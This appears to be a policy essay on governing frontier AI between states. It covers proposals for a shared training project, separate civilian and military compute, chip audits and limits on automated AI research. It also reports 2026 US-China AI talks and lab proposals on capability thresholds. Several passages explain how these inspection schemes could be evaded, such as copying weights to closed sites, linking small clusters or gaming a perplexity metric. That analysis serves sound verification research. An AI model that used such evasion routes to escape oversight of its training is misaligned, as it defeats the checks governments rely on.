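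*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), a paper by a Cambridge researcher, describes a less strict version. One central project would train a model and could pass its weights to licensed public or private bodies, which would adapt it to their own needs. Belfield compares this to an enrichment plant that supplies low-enriched uranium to power stations. Inspectors would watch the licensed bodies for copying and for further training that gave the model dangerous abilities. A defence ministry could in principle hold a licence and keep its own data secret. But stolen weights would be harder to detect than stolen uranium, because inspectors can weigh uranium to see whether any is missing, and copying a model leaves the original in place.

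### Separate sites, staff and chips

India has tried to physically separate its civilian and military nuclear programmes. Under a 2006 plan, it opened 14 of its 22 power reactors, including some under construction, to international inspectors and kept the other eight closed to them. Critics objected that importing uranium for the inspected reactors would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs, so the civilian programme would help the military one even if the inspections worked perfectly.

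With AI, the inspected sites would be the ones that train frontier models. Belfield describes a check at these sites in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds too late may be being used for an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is busy but not what it is calculating, which protects the company's trade secrets.

Copying is again the weak point, because engineers could copy a finished model from an inspected site to a closed military one and go on training it there. Keeping each military site small would limit this training only if the sites couldn't be linked. A site with a tenth of a full cluster's chips would take about ten times as long as the cluster to train a frontier model. But Belfield cites an experiment in which spreading out the training of a small model made it 1.7 to 2.3 times slower. At that rate, ten linked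 sites would take only about twice as long as the full cluster, so a useful limit would have to cover the military's total number of chips or the connections between its sites.

Separation could also make the military's own sites look more suspicious. An army that shares commercial data centres can borrow extra chips in a war. If it could use only its own sites and needed five times its peacetime capacity in a war, four-fifths of its chips would sit idle most of the time. A rival would see a large, guarded data centre with a lot of spare capacity, which is what a secret training run would need. The army would also pay for chips it rarely used and lose the everyday help of the companies' best engineers.

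Still, separate sites would make a crisis less dangerous. A rival that sabotaged a frontier training site would not also disable the computers that run the target's forces, so the target would have less reason to see the sabotage as the start of a war.

### One limit for military and civilian research

Governments could instead limit automated AI research and apply the limit to every project, whoever runs it. A ban on fully autonomous research would leave the armed forces almost everything they use today, including chatbots, targeting software and hacking tools, but they would lose the fastest route to better models. Officials would have to settle awkward cases, such as a drone whose software retrains itself overnight after the enemy changes its radio signals, and could exempt training that uses little computing power.

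Outsiders can't easily see who is directing research. Hendrycks and Khoja would rely on tools such as chip location checks and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. They argue that governments could use the same tools to enforce an earlier limit if waiting until research was fully autonomous proved too late.

A declared limit without inspections is easy to break. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but included no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them inside an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. Automated AI research would be easier to hide behind a civilian purpose, because companies already do some of it openly for commercial reasons.

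A government could move forbidden research into secret military sites if the limit exempts them, but including them would require letting foreign inspectors into some of the most sensitive buildings in the country. A size rule would ease this problem by letting inspectors enter every site large enough for frontier research, military or civilian, while keeping them out of the smaller ones where armed forces run finished models. This is probably the most practical form of separation, but it fails if researchers learn to make frontier models with few chips. Belfield accepts that better algorithms or better ways of training across many sites would weaken any scheme that relies on counting chips.

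Barnett and Scher want governments to build the ability to halt all dangerous AI development on demand. They rate the risk of war as low if the world halts this development and high if the United States runs a national project. They also admit that a halt would be difficult to carry out and would delay AI's benefits. The delay would also affect armed forces that depend on new models.

### The case for one project

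All of these schemes require a rival to track several companies, their subsidiaries and their contracts. A single project would give inspectors one main site to visit and one owner to hold responsible, and would make false alarms less common. If an inspection of a compliant company has a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding a violation, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23 percent with five companies (1 − 0.95⁵), compared with 5 percent for a single project.

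Belfield's partnership would bring together the US government, its allies and Western AI companies, including chipmakers. The partners would buy the next generation of chips, build a cluster in the United States and train one frontier model as a pilot. If the pilot went well, they would build a larger cluster every year or two. Over time, chipmakers would sell their best chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership. Private developers could join it, build smaller models or adapt the partnership's models. Belfield models the arrangement on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and get access according to what they contribute.

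He argues that joint ownership makes secrecy harder. The partners would have to tell one another when a training run would start, how long it would last, and how much computing power and what data it would use. They could pass some of this to China, along with edited results of safety tests. An American president who wanted to launch a surprise attack with the new system would also have to win the support of the allies and companies, or hide the plan from them. And because each cluster would cost far more than the last, a member would find it hard to pay for a secret one of similar size.

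Belfield ranks the partnership against private companies and a purely national project on seven qualities:

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy and safety | Allied partnership | National project | Private companies |
| Security against theft | National project | Allied partnership | Private companies |
| Avoiding hostility, conflict and misuse | Allied partnership | Private companies | National project |
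| Feasibility | Private companies | National project | Allied partnership |

These are one researcher's judgements, but Belfield scores the national project low even though his paper favours centralisation. He writes that other states may fear such a project would use advanced AI against them, and may respond by racing or threatening conflict. In his ranking, frontier work looks more hostile when it is gathered under one government than when it is left with private companies. The partnership scores better because it involves allies and companies, so its advantage depends on how much real power they would have.

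The allies might not have much influence over the project. Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions and to notify or consult them. American security agencies would guard the clusters. An ally that objected could withdraw, but it could not take a finished model or an American data centre with it. China would see a project run by Washington on American soil, modelled on a warplane programme and closed to Chinese participation. The partnership would also continue the restrictions that keep the best chips out of China. Belfield acknowledges that China could feel threatened.

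### Does one owner make up for more secrecy?

A merged project would be a more attractive target for theft and would frighten rivals more. Belfield would protect it with the secure rooms and vetting that classified work already requires, but warns that these measures would probably drive away staff and slow research. He also notes that secrecy contributed to several Cold War panics, including American fears of a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union.

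A rival has reason to attempt sabotage when the chance it assigns to a real bid, p, times its loss if the bid succeeds, L, exceeds what it would lose by attempting sabotage, C. Suppose that while several companies compete, p is 10 percent and L is eight times C. The product is 0.8 C, so the rival holds back. Merging the companies could raise L, because one owner would have all the chips and no close competitor. If L rose to 40 times C, inspections would have to bring p below 2.5 percent, less than a quarter of its earlier level, for the rival to keep holding back.

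Good inspections might achieve that, but Belfield puts agreements with adversaries in the last of five phases, after the partnership has absorbed the remaining private and national projects. Until then, China would face the danger of a concentrated project without any right to inspect it. To reassure a rival through centralisation, a government would have to agree on inspections before the merger.

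Sabotage would also achieve more against a single project. If a rival cripples one of five companies, the other four carry on, but an attack on the only frontier cluster could halt the whole effort. Supporters of deterrence by sabotage might welcome this, since a vulnerable project is easier to deter. But that vulnerability also makes a nervous government more tempted to strike early.

Governments can also make a binding agreement without a single owner by signing a treaty and imposing its terms on private companies by law. They do this with chemical manufacturers, whose plants international inspectors visit under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States would need a law giving officials power over frontier training, and several bills before Congress would move in that direction. Having one accountable owner is therefore an advantage only if rivals can inspect the project from the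 start. Without inspections, a merger removes the visible competition between companies and gives rivals nothing in return.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI, mainly through economic officials. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed to new AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. The first conversation took place in September, as part of trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Former US officials told Chow that such talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This gives Washington a reason to take part and Beijing a reason to be careful about what it reveals.

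During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two sides formalized the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and a channel for "SI incidents", where the Chinese version uses "AI". Just before the visit, Campbell (2026) judged in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but narrower cooperation was possible.

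On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Bessent also wanted each side to be able to warn the other quickly about serious incidents involving its models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear whether an incident on a secret military network would count.

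The next round of the dialogue was due in November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th, and Bessent said the next day that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He told CNBC that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's official account is vaguer, saying that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, without mentioning weapons (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Neither account describes a separate session of the dialogue. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

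As Bessent described it, the understanding covers only the use of military AI. Each country could comply fully while training superintelligence in a secret laboratory. Outsiders would also struggle to check compliance, because a strike that a person approved looks the same as one that a machine launched.

The two militaries talk separately. In September the governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Officers from both countries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, but China's defence ministry mentioned only safety at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). A crisis line could still help if one side wanted to ask whether the other had caused an unexplained failure at a data centre.

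### What the companies have proposed

AI companies have gone further than governments in proposing limits on development. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and revise the limits over time, according to The Next Web. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10.

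Perplexity would be convenient for a treaty because it is a single number. A foreign government could check it on any model whose predictions it could see, but not on a model it didn't know about. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves at tasks by trial and error. His objection matters especially for military models, because a model that had practised breaking into networks could become far more dangerous without getting better at predicting ordinary text.

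Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came closer to a limit on automated research in the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law that would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also place evaluators inside labs and let the government block risky training. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Beijing would have no way to check whether the company had waited.

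Both proposals would affect the armed forces indirectly, since a limit on a company's main model also limits the military versions made from it. But Altman and Brockman proposed an agreement among labs, and Amodei proposed a law for frontier companies. Unless negotiators or lawmakers explicitly included government projects, a defence ministry could probably keep training its own model or retraining one it had downloaded.
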